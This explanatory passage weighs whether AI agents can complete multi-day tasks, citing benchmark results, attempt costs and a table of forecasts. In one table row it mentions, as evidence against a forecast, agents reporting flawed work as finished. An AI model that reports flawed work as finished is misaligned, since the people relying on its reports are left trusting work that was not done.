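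Agents do worse when they have to work out the method themselves. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. On ordinary computer work, the best agent still fully completes fewer than half of the roughly 90-minute tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

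Practice on such work is expensive even if grading is cheap. Suppose a task takes a person three eight-hour days, 15 times as long as a typical OSWorld 2.0 task. If costs grow in proportion, one attempt by Claude Opus 4.8 would cost about $1,080, and a group of eight attempts, as in the earlier reinforcement learning example, would cost $8,640. A developer pays less than these list prices, and newer models may be cheaper, but the same money would still buy 120 attempts at the shorter task. Checkpoints help because they let the agent learn from failed attempts.

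Some work takes days only because other people are slow to reply. An agent organising a party may work for an hour but wait a week for answers. Agents can practise this kind of work in a simulation that skips the waiting, much as ByteDance sped up the clock in browser games. But simulated guests may be more predictable than real ones.

| Question | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
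| Does it ever succeed? | By the end of 2028, an agent will fully complete half the tasks in a public computer-use benchmark that take people a full working day (70% likely). | The best rate is still below 10%, while scores on short tasks keep rising. |
| Is grading cheap? | Agents will become dependable at several days of programming before they can organise a large event. | They master events first. |
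| Is the prerequisite improving? | Completion rates on long tasks will rise along with agents' ability to notice their own mistakes. | Long tasks improve but agents still report flawed work as finished. |
| Do scores, reliability and adoption differ? | Companies will widely use agents for work lasting days while people still step in regularly. | Wide use begins only once agents rarely need help. |

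The link between long work and noticing mistakes is the least certain of these, because long work may depend more on something else, such as better memory. Noticing mistakes is still a reasonable guess, since the agents in OSWorld 2.0 neglected to check for errors.

The adoption forecast is based on Waymo, whose cars reached half a million rides a week with remote staff ready to help. An office agent could likewise ask a person for help whenever it gets stuck, but only if it can detect that it is stuck. The agents in Artificial Analysis' office test seldom noticed their own mistakes.
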